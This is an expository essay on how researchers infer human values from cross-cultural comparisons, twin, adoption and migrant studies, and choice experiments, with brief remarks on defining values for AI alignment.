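In the late 1880s, the English anthropologist Edward Tylor presented a comparison of marriage customs in several hundred societies. The statistician Francis Galton asked how many of the cases were independent, since some societies might have copied a custom from others or inherited it from common ancestors. This difficulty is known as *Galton's problem*.

Agreement among societies is much stronger evidence when each society formed its values independently. Suppose each of 60 societies were equally likely to approve or disapprove of a rule, and each decided independently. The chance that they would all agree is 1 in 2⁵⁹, or less than one in 500 million billion. If the 60 societies instead descended from three earlier ones and kept their rules, there are only three independent cases, and the chance of agreement is one in four.

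Societies may share a rule for three reasons. They may have inherited it, through culture or genes, from common ancestors (*shared descent*). They may have adopted it from outsiders such as missionaries, traders or conquerors (*borrowing*). Or they may have faced similar problems and arrived at similar solutions (*shared problems*). For example, a rule that parents should feed their children is an obvious solution to the helplessness of infants.

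Curry and colleagues used a sample designed to reduce Galton's problem, with one society from each of 60 cultural regions. This limits the effect of recent copying between neighbours, but it can't remove influences that reached several regions, such as Christianity and Islam, or anything inherited from the distant ancestors of all humans. The ethnographers are another shared influence, since many came from a few Western countries and may have noticed the virtues they already recognised.

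If societies agreed only because they borrowed from one another, their agreement would be better evidence of contact between them than of what people value. Agreement that arises because societies face the same problems is more informative about values. A value realist could still object that a rule may keep a society going without being true. A constructivist could reply that most people want their children to live and their neighbours not to rob them, so a rule that achieves this has some connection with what they value. On that view, the process that produced the rule doesn't make it worse evidence of people's values.

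### The same list in a different order

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz asked people about their values directly. In *Universals in the Content and Structure of Values* (1992), he used samples from a wide range of countries, mostly teachers and students, who rated how important each of a long list of values was as a guiding principle in their lives. He proposed that these values express ten basic ones, which form a circle:

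> self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity and tradition, benevolence, universalism, and back to self-direction

Values close together on the circle have compatible aims, and people who care a lot about one tend to care about the other. Values on opposite sides tend to conflict, so someone who puts great weight on power (status and control over others) will usually put less on universalism (concern for everyone's welfare and for nature). Schwartz found roughly this pattern in most of his samples, so the finding is fairly robust.

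The pattern doesn't determine which values people put first. A devout villager and a rebellious art student could both fit the circle perfectly and want opposite things. The same is true of Curry's seven rules, which people could rank in 5,040 different ways. Two societies might agree on the whole list and still disagree whenever a man has to choose between protecting his brother and telling his village the truth. Curry and colleagues interpreted the exception from Chuuk as a similar case, in which admiration for boldness outweighed respect for property.

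Societies also agree to some extent on how to rank values. Schwartz and Anat Bardi compared average ratings across many countries in *Value Hierarchies Across Cultures* (2001). Benevolence usually came first. In Schwartz's scheme it means concern for people one is close to, so many people share the priority of the mother who puts her own child before a stranger's. Self-direction and universalism usually ranked near benevolence, and power usually came last or close to last.

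Averages can hide disagreement, though. If half the people in each of two countries put benevolence first and universalism last, and the other half did the reverse, the two countries would have identical averages despite sharp disagreement within each. In surveys using Schwartz's values, most of the variation is between people in the same country, and twin studies suggest that genes account for some of it. Ratings of general values also don't show how much more a mother owes her own child than another child, which is what she needs to know when she has money for only one school fee.

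### When the same score means different things

Comparing ratings across countries also requires *measurement invariance*, which means that the questionnaire works the same way in each of them. A simple model shows what can go wrong. Suppose a person's answer to a question depends on how much she really cares about the value, v, in the following way:

> answer = a + b × v

Here a is the answer she would give if v were zero, and b is how strongly her answer responds to v. Both can vary between countries, for example if a translator chose a warmer word for "obedient" or if people consider it rude to give anything a low mark.

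Suppose b is 1 in two countries, but a is 1 in the first and 3 in the second. If v, how strongly people actually care about obedience, is 4 in the first country and 3 in the second, their average answers will be 5 and 6. The country where people care less gets the higher score. Nobody could tell this from the answers alone, because v can't be identified until something fixes a and b.

Researchers usually test for three levels of invariance by looking at how people answer several questions about the same value:

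| Level | What must be the same in each country | What one can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which questions go with which value | Whether the values have the same general structure |
| Metric | Also b, for each question | How values relate to one another and to other things |
| Scalar | Also a, for each question | Average levels of a value |

Eldad Davidov, Peter Schmidt and Schwartz applied these tests to a short version of Schwartz's questionnaire in *Bringing Values Back In* (2008), using a survey of European countries. After merging some neighbouring values that people's answers didn't separate, they found the first two levels of invariance across all the countries, but not the third. So the evidence for a common structure is better than the evidence for any ranking of countries by how much they care about each value.

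Schwartz recommends subtracting each person's average rating from each of their ratings, which removes a general habit of giving high marks. It doesn't correct the error caused by one badly translated word. It also makes someone who cares passionately about every value look the same as someone who cares mildly about every value, if both rank the values in the same order.

### Values that are moving apart

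If shared problems produced the agreement between societies, one might expect countries to become more alike as they industrialise and their people watch the same films. Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev tested this in *Worldwide Divergence of Values* (2024) using the World Values Survey, which has asked people in dozens of countries similar questions over about four decades. They measured how far apart the countries' answers were in each period.

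They found that values had diverged overall. The gap grew most on questions about tolerance and self-expression, such as whether homosexuality or divorce is ever justifiable, and mainly between rich Western countries and the rest of the world. But countries in the same region became more alike. Neighbouring countries may have borrowed from one another or changed for similar reasons, so Galton's problem arises here too.

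A lack of measurement invariance threatens this finding less than it would a ranking of countries at one moment. If a warmer translation adds two points to one country's answers in every survey, it affects the size of the gap but can't make it grow. The finding would be in doubt if the meaning of a question had changed more in some countries than in others, which is possible over forty years. The choice of questions also matters. The survey's designers were interested in how modern life changes values and asked about subjects on which they expected change, whereas Curry and colleagues looked for rules they expected to find everywhere.

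The survey asks people to choose, from a list, a few qualities that children should learn at home. In the early surveys, similar proportions of Australians and Pakistanis chose obedience. The proportion has since fallen in Australia and risen in Pakistan. Yet deferring to superiors is one of the seven behaviours that Curry and colleagues found people approve of around the world. Because people can choose only a few qualities, an Australian parent who leaves out obedience probably values others more, rather than thinking it bad for children to do as they are told.

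## Twins, adoptees and migrants: separating genes from culture

Studies of twins, adoptees and migrants try to show how much of the difference between people comes from their genes and how much from their culture or upbringing. An Australian parent and a Pakistani parent, for example, may disagree about obedience even though they share almost all of their evolutionary history. The studies do not aim to show that whatever natural selection gave both parents is the standard and everything their countries taught them is a later addition, though their shared history makes that view tempting.

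### The evolved layer as a reference point

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) defines values as systematic preferences and traces them to living things' need to stay alive. For example, an animal's sense of taste makes it spit out bitter berries, which might be poisonous. Heylighen calls this sense a *vicarious selector*, a term from the psychologist Donald Campbell, because it rules out a bad action before the action can kill the animal. Selectors that evolved later tend to prevent harm further in advance. Pain makes an animal pull back from thorns, while an animal that can imagine the pain avoids the thorn bush.

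On this account, people's tastes, fears and attachments are imperfect proxies for survival and reproduction. A taste for sweetness, for example, can lead someone to eat poisonous fruit. Heylighen thinks that even our sense of fairness or beauty comes partly from instincts too old for us to explain. But he counts learned associations, beliefs and social norms as parts of the same system. He compares a person's choices to the outcome of a discussion among many mechanisms, and doesn't claim that the oldest one should prevail.

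Some people who work on AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems do what humans want, would give the evolved layer more authority. They propose defining human values as the preferences that natural selection produced and nearly everyone shares. An AI could then study those values as a branch of biology. It would learn that humans like flowers and mild weather and strongly want to avoid extinction. The definition would leave out most of the preferences on which people disagree.

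Street needed only the premise that selection strongly influenced our values, but this proposal requires someone to identify which values came from selection and decide which of those to keep. Selection also gave us a taste for sugar that now makes many people ill, and probably a readiness to favour our own group. Supporters of the proposal would deal with the taste for sugar by asking what people would want if they knew more and thought longer, which brings back all the difficulties of idealisation.

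Some evolved preferences may also depend on upbringing. Suppose people who grow up in danger come to care more about the unity of their group, and this tendency is an adaptation. Then natural selection has produced a rule for responding to childhood conditions, and we can't tell what the rule implies for a particular person without knowing how they grew up.

### Whether genes can specify a value

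There is also a dispute about whether genes can specify values at all. The AI researcher Alex Turner (2022), in *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome*, argues that they mostly can't:

1. People learn concepts such as death, family and status. The brain probably stores them in the cortex, which Turner thinks starts out largely random.
2. Where and how the brain stores a concept differs from person to person, so nothing fixed at conception could pick out the right spot.
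3. Genes therefore can't build a circuit that responds whenever someone thinks about death, and so can't directly make people afraid of it.
4. They must work through something simpler, such as basic rewards and a general ability to learn.

Turner compares this to the position of engineers who want an AI to value trees. Before they train it, they can't write a program that finds its concept of a tree, because they don't know where in the network the concept will form.

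He makes an exception for the senses, whose signals arrive at predictable places. Genes could connect a detector for cute faces to the nerve cells of the eye. If he is right, the mother's genes could make her respond to the sound of crying, but they couldn't build in a response to the thought that this child is *hers*.

Turner says that people born blind also care about other people, although their brains are organised very differently. This is his reply to the suggestion that the concept of a person ends up in roughly the same part of everyone's brain. He first put the chance that genes can reach several such mental events at 4%, raised it to 8% after talking to another researcher, then cut it to 3% after reading that chicks' supposedly innate pecking could be traced to movements they had made inside the egg.

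A commenter on Turner's essay raised a better objection. Animals had circuits for fear and hunger long before they had a cortex, and the cortex learns partly by predicting what those older circuits will do. The idea of a dangerous stranger would then become attached to fear as the brain learned it, and genes would not have to specify where in the brain that idea is located. Turner thought this might be partly true but knew of no evidence that would justify confidence in it. If it is true, genes can reliably produce a value, but only in someone who has the right experiences.

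Critics who know behaviour genetics, the study of how genes contribute to differences in behaviour, have two further replies to Turner's argument. They point out that genes can build a spine without first locating a finished one, but this doesn't fully answer the argument, because a spine grows in the same place in everybody. They also point out that differences in quite abstract values, including political and religious ones, are partly genetic.

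But this second reply is compatible with what Turner says. A genetic variant might make new experiences more exciting. People who carried it would tend to care more about stimulation, one of Schwartz's ten values, and researchers would find that the value was partly genetic even though no gene specified the value itself.

A trait can also come from genes even when the differences in it between people do not. Genes give nearly everyone two legs, so differences in the number of legs people have come mostly from accidents. If selection had given every mother the same attachment to her child, a study of differences between mothers would find no genetic contribution to that attachment.

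### How the twin method works

*Heritability* is the share of the differences between people in a population that is due to their genetic differences. It doesn't measure how much of any one person's values came from her genes.

Identical twins have the same genes. Fraternal twins share, on average, half of the genes that vary between people. Researchers divide the differences in a value into three parts that add up to 1: the part due to genes (A), the part due to surroundings that make twins alike, such as their family and neighbourhood (C), and the rest (E). The correlation between twins, which is 1 if they always match and 0 if they are no more alike than strangers, is then:

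> identical twins: A + C
>
> fraternal twins: ½A + C

Suppose the correlations are 0.50 and 0.30. Subtracting the second line from the first removes C and leaves ½A = 0.20. So A is 0.40, C is 0.10, and E is the remaining 0.50.

This is the kind of second equation that was missing for the mother's conviction, but it divides up her differences from other people, not the conviction itself.

E, usually called the *non-shared environment*, includes measurement error as well as the effects of friends, teachers and accidents. If a child picks the wrong answer because he is bored, that counts towards E.

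The equations hold only if:

- identical twins don't have more similar surroundings than fraternal twins in ways that affect the value
- parents don't resemble each other genetically in ways that affect it
- the effects of different genes simply add up
- genes and surroundings are independent, so that neither influences the other or changes its effect

### What twins say they value

*Genetic and environmental influences on girls' and boys' gender-typed and gender-neutral values* (Knafo and Spinath, 2011) reports the first twin study of children's values, covering 271 pairs of German twins aged 7 to 11. The study placed the children on the two main dimensions of Schwartz's circle. Heritability was 0.34 for the dimension that contrasts openness to change with conservation (security, conformity and tradition), and 0.49 for the dimension that contrasts concern for others with the pursuit of power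 and achievement. Non-shared environment and measurement error accounted for the remaining variation, and the shared family environment accounted for none.

In *Values in Middle Childhood*, Uzefovsky, Döring and Knafo-Noam (2015) studied 174 pairs of seven-year-old twins in Israel. An experimenter showed each child 20 cartoon stickers with captions such as "to help others" or "to be rich and powerful". Each twin separately sorted the stickers by importance.

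| Value | Identical twins | Fraternal twins | Genes | Shared environment | Rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power and achievement | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0 | 0.53 |
| Concern for others | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Conservation | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Openness to change | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.81 |

The top row doesn't match the equations, which give a heritability of 0.34. The researchers' full model gave almost the same heritability, 0.33, with 0.11 for the shared environment. But a model without any shared environment fitted the data about as well, so they followed normal practice and preferred the simpler model, which raised the heritability estimate to 0.47. With only 62 identical pairs, the data were consistent with a shared-environment effect anywhere between 0 and 0.43, so "no effect of the family" means that the study couldn't detect one.

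The estimated effect of the shared environment on conservation, for example, is zero, even though children from religious families cared more about conservation than other children did. Twins share their family's religion, so any effect it has should appear in that estimate. The sample may have been too small to show the effect. Or religious parents may pass on genes that make their children more conservative, in which case religion itself explains less of the difference than it seems to.

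Studying twins alone can't show much about what parents teach. Kandler, Gottschling and Spinath therefore studied 399 pairs of German twins, also aged 7 to 11, together with their parents in *Genetic and Environmental Parent–Child Transmission of Value Orientations* (2016). (Spinath worked on both German studies, so they may have some families in common.) A child gets half her genes from each parent, so the twins' results predict how closely she should resemble a parent through genes alone. Any further resemblance would suggest that the parent had passed on the value in some other way.

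For self-direction, heritability was 0.39, so genes alone would produce a correlation of about 0.20 between parent and child. The actual correlations ranged from 0.12 to 0.24, which leaves little for teaching to explain. Averaged across eight values, genes accounted for 26% of the differences between children, and direct transmission from parents accounted for about 1%. The non-shared environment and measurement error accounted for 65% of the differences, or about half of them after correcting for unreliable answers.

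The prediction assumes that the same genes affect self-direction at nine and at forty. If they don't, genes should produce a parent-child correlation below 0.20, and teaching could explain more of the observed resemblance.

Parents can also have a large influence that no study of differences would detect. Both generations in Kandler's study put power last. If nearly all German parents taught their children not to boss others around, the lesson might work well and still account for none of the differences between the children. Parents may also influence two siblings in different ways, but this influence counts as part of the non-shared environment.

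These are only a few studies, but most others have had similar results. In *Beyond culture and the family*, Twito and Knafo-Noam (2020) reviewed every published twin study of human values. In most studies, identical twins were more alike than fraternal twins for most values. The heritability estimates that differed reliably from zero ranged from 24.5% to 85.7%, and the shared environment usually mattered less than genes.

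There is also some evidence from DNA, which doesn't depend on any assumption about twins. Zacharopoulos, Lancaster and colleagues (2016), in *The genetics of neuroticism and human values*, added up the small effects of many genetic variants to give each person a *polygenic score* for neuroticism, a tendency to worry and feel distress. People's scores were related to their values, and the relation rose and fell smoothly around Schwartz's circle. This fits the idea that genes affect values through temperament, though it doesn't show that they do.

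So it is hard to argue that genes have nothing to do with differences in people's values, but the exact percentages are much less reliable.

### Three answers from the same two numbers

The correlations of 0.50 and 0.30 gave a heritability of 0.40 only because of the assumptions. Here is what happens when one of them is slightly wrong:

| What is true of the twins | Genes | Shared environment | Rest |
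|---|---|---|---|
| All the assumptions hold | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Fraternal twins share 60% of the relevant genetic differences, not 50% | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| More similar treatment adds 0.10 to the correlation between identical twins | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

Testing more twins couldn't show which of these rows is right, because they all predict the same two correlations. Heritability can't be identified from those correlations without other evidence about how twins are treated and how their parents chose each other.

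The second row covers the possible effects of people marrying partners like themselves. Kandler and colleagues found no reliable similarity between husbands and wives in benevolence or power, but their scores correlated at 0.28 for stimulation and 0.24 for security. Couples could grow alike by living together, which wouldn't affect the genes they pass on. But if they chose each other partly for inherited traits, their fraternal twins would share more than half of the genetic differences relevant to those traits.

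The equations sometimes give impossible results. For achievement, identical twins in Kandler's study correlated at 0.47 and same-sex fraternal twins at only 0.03. The equations then give a heritability of 0.88 and a shared-environment component of −0.41, but a share of variance can't be negative. With the opposite-sex fraternal twins, who correlated at 0.22, heritability is 0.50 and the shared-environment component is roughly zero. Some genes may work only in combination, which would make identical twins much more alike than any other relatives. Or, with about 130 pairs in each group, the pattern may be mostly chance.

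### When genes and upbringing arrive together

The last assumption on the list is the least plausible. Genes and surroundings can be correlated in three ways:

- *Passively*: parents supply both the genes and the home.
- *Evocatively*: other people respond to traits that a child has partly because of her genes.
- *Actively*: people seek out surroundings that suit them.

Suppose teachers tend to put tall children in charge, and children who have been in charge come to enjoy power. Identical twins are more alike in height than fraternal twins, so a twin study would find that the love of power was heritable. That finding would be correct by the definition of heritability, but the genetic influence would depend on the teachers' habit, and a school could end it by choosing leaders by lot.

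The woman who values obedience may be a case of passive correlation. Uzefovsky and colleagues cite a study that followed people for 26 years and found that those whose parents had been restrictive tended to value conformity more and self-direction less as adults. Strict parents may have taught their children to conform. But parents who are strict because they are cautious might also pass on genes for caution, and their children might have turned out conformist even in a more relaxed home.

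Adoption can separate the effects of genes and teaching. Suppose mothers and the children they bear and raise correlate at 0.20 on some value. This could come entirely from genes, with a heritability of 0.40, or entirely from teaching. Now suppose adopted children correlate at 0.05 with their adoptive mothers, from whom they inherit no genes. If teaching works equally well in both kinds of family, it accounts for 0.05 of the original 0.20 and genes account for the other 0.15, which makes heritability 0.30.

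The essay *Twin heritability models can tell you whatever you want to hear* discusses models that geneticists applied to American IQ scores. It argues that if culture passes from parents to children in the same pattern as genes, nobody can tell the two apart without data from separated families. Such data are also flawed, because agencies may place children with families like the ones they came from. Agencies also reject applicants whose homes seem unsuitable, so adoptive homes differ less than other homes do, which makes upbringing look less important than it is.

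### Lewontin's objection

The American geneticist Richard Lewontin had a deeper objection. In *The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes* (1974), he argued that dividing up the differences in a population doesn't reveal what causes what, because the effect of a gene can depend on its surroundings. A small invented example shows how badly things can go. The numbers say how much people value obedience as adults:

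| | Strict home | Easygoing home | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First set of genes | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Second set of genes | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Average | 4 | 4 | 4 |

In a hypothetical example, children with one set of genes rebel against strict parents but want to please easygoing ones, and children with another set do the opposite. Upbringing matters a lot for every child, since a different home would have changed the result by 4 points, and different genes would have changed it by just as much. But these effects cancel out on average, so someone who compared only the averages would conclude that neither genes nor upbringing mattered.

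A twin study would instead make obedience appear entirely genetic. Suppose the two sets of genes are equally common, as are the two kinds of home, and chance decides which child grows up in which home. Identical twins raised together have the same genes and the same home, so they always match and their correlation is 1. Fraternal twins share a home and, say, have the same set of genes three times out of four, which makes their correlation 0.5. The equations then give a heritability of 1 and a shared environment effect of 0.

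Identical twins separated at birth and sent to homes at random would match only half the time, a correlation of 0, which would usually be taken to mean that obedience isn't genetic at all. Two respectable methods would then give the highest and lowest possible estimates of genetic influence for the same people, and a larger sample would not bring the estimates closer.

A defender of twin studies could say that complete reversals like this one must be rare in real values, and that is probably right. But a simple model in which effects add up would fit the twins in this example perfectly, so it is less reassuring that such models usually fit the data well.

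Lewontin thought that even when the effects of genes and environment add together, dividing variation between them describes one population in its current surroundings. It doesn't predict what would happen if those surroundings changed.

### How culture changes heritability

Culture is one of the main things that change those surroundings. *Cultural Evolution of Genetic Heritability* (Uchiyama, Spicer and Muthukrishna, 2022) argues that heritability therefore depends on culture. In the simplest case, culture changes how much people's upbringings differ. Suppose genetic differences contribute 4 units of variation in some value and differences in upbringing contribute 6. Heritability is 4 out of 10, or 0.40. Then the country adopts a single school curriculum, everyone starts watching the same television programmes, and the contribution of upbringing falls to 2. Heritability is now 4 out of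 6, or about 0.67, although nobody's genes have changed.

Uchiyama and colleagues also argue that culture can hide, reveal or even reverse a gene's effect. Where everyone must attend the same church and nobody may speak freely about it, a temperament that inclines people to doubt may make little difference to the values they profess. If the law changes and people can leave, those with that temperament may leave first, and this new freedom would make religious values more heritable.

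Something similar may happen as children grow up. Uzefovsky and colleagues cite a study in which the heritability of religious values rose from 29% in adolescence to 41% in young adulthood, while the influence of the shared environment fell from 44% to 37%. They suggest that genes had no detectable effect on openness to change in the seven-year-olds they studied because adults arrange most of what children that age do. In a society where elders continue to arrange people's lives into adulthood, such an effect might appear much later.

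This limits what one can conclude from studies of German and Israeli children. A heritability of 0.49 for concern about others applies to German children early this century and may be quite wrong for their great-grandparents. Heritability can even differ between groups in the same classrooms. Knafo and Spinath studied children whose values were unusual for their sex. Genes explained about three-quarters of what set apart the girls who cared unusually little about others, but none of what set apart the boys who cared an unusual amount.

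### Migrants and their children

Economists often compare people who live in the same country but whose families come from different ones. If these people still differ in the ways their ancestral countries do, the laws and wages of the country they now share can't easily explain those differences.

Raquel Fernández and Alessandra Fogli used this design in *Culture: An Empirical Investigation of Beliefs, Work, and Fertility* (2009). They took 1970 American census records of women born in the United States to parents born abroad, and looked up how many women worked and how many children women typically had in each woman's parents' country in 1950. Women whose parents came from countries where more women worked tended to work more themselves, and those whose parents came from countries with larger families tended to have more children. The relation was stronger in groups whose members lived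 close together, which would be expected if neighbours were keeping customs alive and harder to explain if only genes were involved.

In *Understanding Cultural Persistence and Change* (2021), Paola Giuliano and Nathan Nunn asked why some groups keep their customs longer than others. Following tradition makes more sense when the climate is stable across generations, because what worked for one's grandparents will probably still work. Giuliano and Nunn found that people whose ancestors lived in a climate that changed more between generations cared less about tradition. Among the children of immigrants to the United States, those whose ancestors came from less stable climates were also less likely to marry within their own group or speak its language at home. So the effect of ancestry in a study like Fernández and Fogli's may depend partly on how much each group values keeping its customs.

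Migrant studies hold the present environment only roughly fixed. Two women in the same city may face different employers, neighbours and amounts of prejudice because of where their parents came from. Ancestry also combines customs with genes and the schooling and money the parents brought with them. Researchers can compare women with similar education, but if a family's values influenced how long its daughters stayed at school, that comparison removes part of the effect they want to measure.

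The people who leave a country are also rarely typical of it. Suppose women in one country want four children on average and women in another want two, and that the daughters of emigrants want 2.8 and 2.2. Measured against the national averages, 0.6 of a gap of 2 has survived, or 30%. But if most emigrants from the first country came from its cities, where women wanted only three, the gap between the two groups of emigrants was 1, and their daughters kept 60% of it. A researcher can't tell which figure is right without knowing what the emigrants valued before they left, which a census of their daughters doesn't record.

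Children adopted from abroad as babies could help to separate the effects of genes and custom, because they have the genes of one country and the upbringing of another. If girls born in the first country and adopted by families in the second grew up to want 2.2 children, like the families' other daughters, that would be a good reason to think the difference between the two countries came from custom. But parents who give up a baby for adoption aren't typical of their country.

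## Choices that change with the way a question is put

A woman who tells an interviewer that she wants two children might have said three if he had first asked about her sisters' families. The interview is one of the things that form her values, and she may have had no number in mind until he asked. Twin researchers would still count the difference between the two answers as measurement error, which assumes that there is a right number and that at least one answer is wrong.

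### Two bets and a coffee mug

Around 1970, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic showed people pairs of bets that were worth about the same on average. One bet gave a good chance of a small prize, and the other a small chance of a large one. Many people chose the safer bet, but when they had to name a price for each, they asked more for the riskier one. Gamblers in a Las Vegas casino later did the same with their own money.

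The prices people put on two bets can contradict the choice they make between them. Suppose a woman would sell the safer bet for $5 and the long shot for $8, but chooses the safer bet when offered one or the other. Her prices imply that the long shot is worth more to her, and yet she turns it down. A common explanation is that naming a price makes people think about the size of the prize, while choosing makes them think about the chance of winning.

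Lichtenstein and Slovic concluded that people often *construct* a preference while they answer, using whatever the question brings to mind. If so, the price and the choice do not measure a single underlying preference. The claim covers many preferences but not all. Hardly anyone has a settled price for a bet, but the mother was attached to her daughter long before any interview. She might still have to construct an answer if asked how many strangers' school fees that attachment was worth.

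*Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes a similar experiment by Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler. Some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money. Others were given the mug first and then said at what prices they would sell it. Both groups would go home with either a mug or some money, so they faced the same options. The median value was $3.12 for the choosers and $7.12 for the sellers. People seem to mind losing a mug more than they enjoy gaining one. That explains the gap, but it doesn't show which price is too high or too low.

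### Arguing for the opposite view

People can also defend a choice they didn't make. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* describes a 2005 experiment by Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues in which participants chose the more attractive face from pairs of photographs. The experimenters sometimes secretly swapped the photographs and asked why the participant had chosen the face now in front of them. Some participants gave reasons for preferring the face they had rejected. Psychologists call this *choice blindness*.

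Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tried the same with moral opinions. They asked 160 people in a park to rate 12 statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). About half rated general principles, and the rest rated current issues, such as whether the government should monitor e-mail to fight crime and terrorism. By the time each participant turned back to the first page, glue on the clipboard had pulled away a slip of paper and exposed new versions of two statements. "Forbidden" had become "permitted", for example, but the participant's rating was unchanged. The participant then read three answers aloud and explained them.

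Participants either corrected the reversal or said afterwards that something had felt wrong for 44.4% of the reversed principles and 50% of the reversed issues. 69% of participants accepted at least one reversal. Three raters who didn't know the original answers read what the participants had said. By their unanimous judgement, 53% of participants had argued for the opposite of their original view at least once. Participants missed almost a third of the reversals even where they had marked the end of the scale. Those who described their moral opinions as strong noticed no more reversals than the others.

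Politeness could explain some of this, since the experimenter repeated each altered answer back to the participant before asking for reasons. But participants who did notice said they must have misread the question, which isn't very embarrassing. Forgetting probably isn't the whole explanation either. *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* draws the conclusion in its title from an experiment in which participants noticed only 40.5% of 264 altered ratings.

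It would be premature to conclude that these people had no moral views. Hall and colleagues point out that we would then have to say the same of about half the Swedish population, on issues that were widely covered in the newspapers. Many people know decent arguments on both sides of such issues, and a rating in one's own handwriting is normally good evidence of what one thinks. Some commitments may also be firmer than the opinions people offer in support of them. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* reports that 56 participants noticed only 40% of the changes to their political answers, yet nobody who had named a presidential candidate at the start switched to another by the end. That was a small group, and they had presumably thought about their vote before.

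### Ranking only what never conflicts

Economists usually infer what people prefer from what they choose. When the same person chooses differently in different frames, they have to drop some of her choices or draw fewer conclusions. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, mostly draw fewer conclusions. Their rule is roughly:

> x ranks above y if and only if the person never chooses y when x is available.

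Infante and colleagues describe a study in which workers chose a free snack for delivery a week later. The workers were more likely to pick something unhealthy if they chose in the late afternoon, when most of them were presumably hungrier. Suppose one worker picks an apple after lunch and a Mars bar at five o'clock, but never takes a stale biscuit if either is on offer. The rule ranks the apple and the Mars bar above the biscuit but doesn't rank them against each other.

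The rule can't produce a circular ranking. If A ranked above B, B above C and C above A, a person offered all three could never choose any of them, because something ranked higher would always be available, but she has to choose one. Carlsmith's traveller, for example, has circular preferences among New York, San Francisco and Los Angeles. Suppose she picks New York when offered all three. New York then ranks above San Francisco, and San Francisco above Los Angeles, but New York and Los Angeles stay unranked because she has chosen each when the other was available.

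But the rule gives no answer in the cases where people most want one, and each new frame can only remove rankings. Bernheim and Rangel therefore allow an investigator to discard suspect choices, such as those a person made while someone was confusing or manipulating her. This is easy to misuse. If a man chooses one thing a day ahead and another when the moment comes, some will trust the earlier choice because he was calmer, and others will trust the later one because only then could he properly appreciate the reward. Bernheim and Rangel say that we can't tell which choice to trust from his choices alone.

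It can also be hard to say what counts as a frame. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking whether a feature would change if somebody else made the decision. A car's colour wouldn't, but "chosen by the mother in a hurry" would no longer apply if her brother chose, so it is part of the frame. Suppose the mother would spend her savings on her daughter's treatment if asked at the hospital bed, but would give half to famine relief if asked after a seminar. The rule leaves these options unranked. An investigator could rank them by discarding the bedside answer, but that assumes people judge better when they are calm. Choosing a procedure for idealising her values required the same kind of assumption.

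### Who wants the pension

Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, get more out of inconsistent choices by assuming more. Imagine a firm where 40% of new employees join the pension scheme when they must opt in, and 85% join when they must opt out. Goldin and Reck's method relies on four assumptions:

1. The default doesn't change what anyone prefers.
2. The employees who face one default are otherwise like those who face the other.
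3. Anyone who would make the same choice under both defaults prefers what she chooses.
4. The default only ever pulls people towards itself.

Nobody sees the same employee start work under both defaults, but the two totals are enough to work out the size of each group. The 40% who opt in acted against the default, so by the fourth assumption they would also have joined under automatic enrollment. Likewise, the 15% who opt out would have stayed out if joining had required opting in. The remaining 45% follow whichever default they are given.

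| Employees | Must opt in | Must opt out | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Want to enrol | Join | Join | 40% |
| Don't want to enrol | Stay out | Stay out | 15% |
| Follow the default | Stay out | Join | 45% |

Of the 55% of employees who choose consistently, about 73% (40 out of 55) prefer to enrol. The choices of the other 45% don't show what they prefer. If none of them want a pension, 40% of all employees do, and if all of them want one, 85% do. A larger firm with the same percentages would give the same range, because the share of all employees who want a pension can't be determined from these two numbers.

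The range is wider without the fourth assumption, because some employees might be contrarians who join only when joining is not the default. Contrarians would be among both the 40% who opt in and the 15% who opt out, so they can't make up more than 15% of the staff. If they do make up 15%, only 25% of employees would join under both defaults and nobody would stay out under both. The share of employees who prefer to enrol could then be anywhere from 25% to 100%.

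### What would narrow the range

Goldin and Reck applied their method to a large American firm that switched from opting in to opting out in 1998. Enrolment was 49.1% before the switch and 85.9% after it. The results depend heavily on what one assumes:

| Assumptions | Imagined firm | American firm |
|---|---|---|
| The first three only | 25–100% | 35–100% |
| All four | 40–85% | 49–86% |
| Also, consistent choosers are at least as likely to want a pension as default-followers | 40–73% | 49–78% |
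| Also, they are equally likely to want one | 73% | 78% |

Some evidence supported the third row. Groups of employees who more often ignored the default, such as the better paid, were also keener on the pension, which makes the last row doubtful. A weaker version assumes only that consistent choosers and default-followers with the same pay, age, sex and race are alike, and gives an estimate of 75% for the whole firm. Goldin and Reck also tried a model in which people ignore the default when enough is at stake for them, which gives 69%. All these estimates suggest that most employees wanted the pension, although the data alone barely show that half of them did.

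A better approach is to change how easily people can act on their preferences. Suppose the imagined firm gives some employees, picked at random, a form that takes one click, and 50% of them join when they must opt in and 70% when they must opt out. Now 50% want to enrol, 30% don't, and only 20% follow the default, so the possible range for the share who want the pension narrows to between 50% and 70%. The easier form has made another 25% of employees consistent, and 40% of them want to enrol, far below the 73% among those who were already consistent. If the remaining default-followers resemble this 25%, then 58% of all employees want the pension. The calculation assumes that an easier form changes only whether people act on their preferences, not what they prefer.

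The third assumption rules out mistakes that people make under *both* defaults, so the method cannot detect them. An employee who cares too much about this month's money may refuse the pension however the firm presents it, and the method will count her as not wanting one. In the American firm, most consistent choosers under 30 who earned less than $20,000 preferred not to enrol. They may have been impatient, but many may have had a good reason, because employees kept the firm's contributions only if they stayed for two years, and the groups least keen on the pension were also the most likely to leave before then.

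### A rational agent inside the chooser

Many economists treat choices that depend on how a question is framed as mistakes, and try to work out what the person would have chosen without those mistakes. Infante and colleagues call this *preference purification*. They object that it pictures a human being as a perfectly rational agent, with complete and consistent preferences, trapped inside a psychological shell that gets distracted and tempted. Psychologists have explained a good deal about the shell, but no one has explained how the agent would get its preferences.

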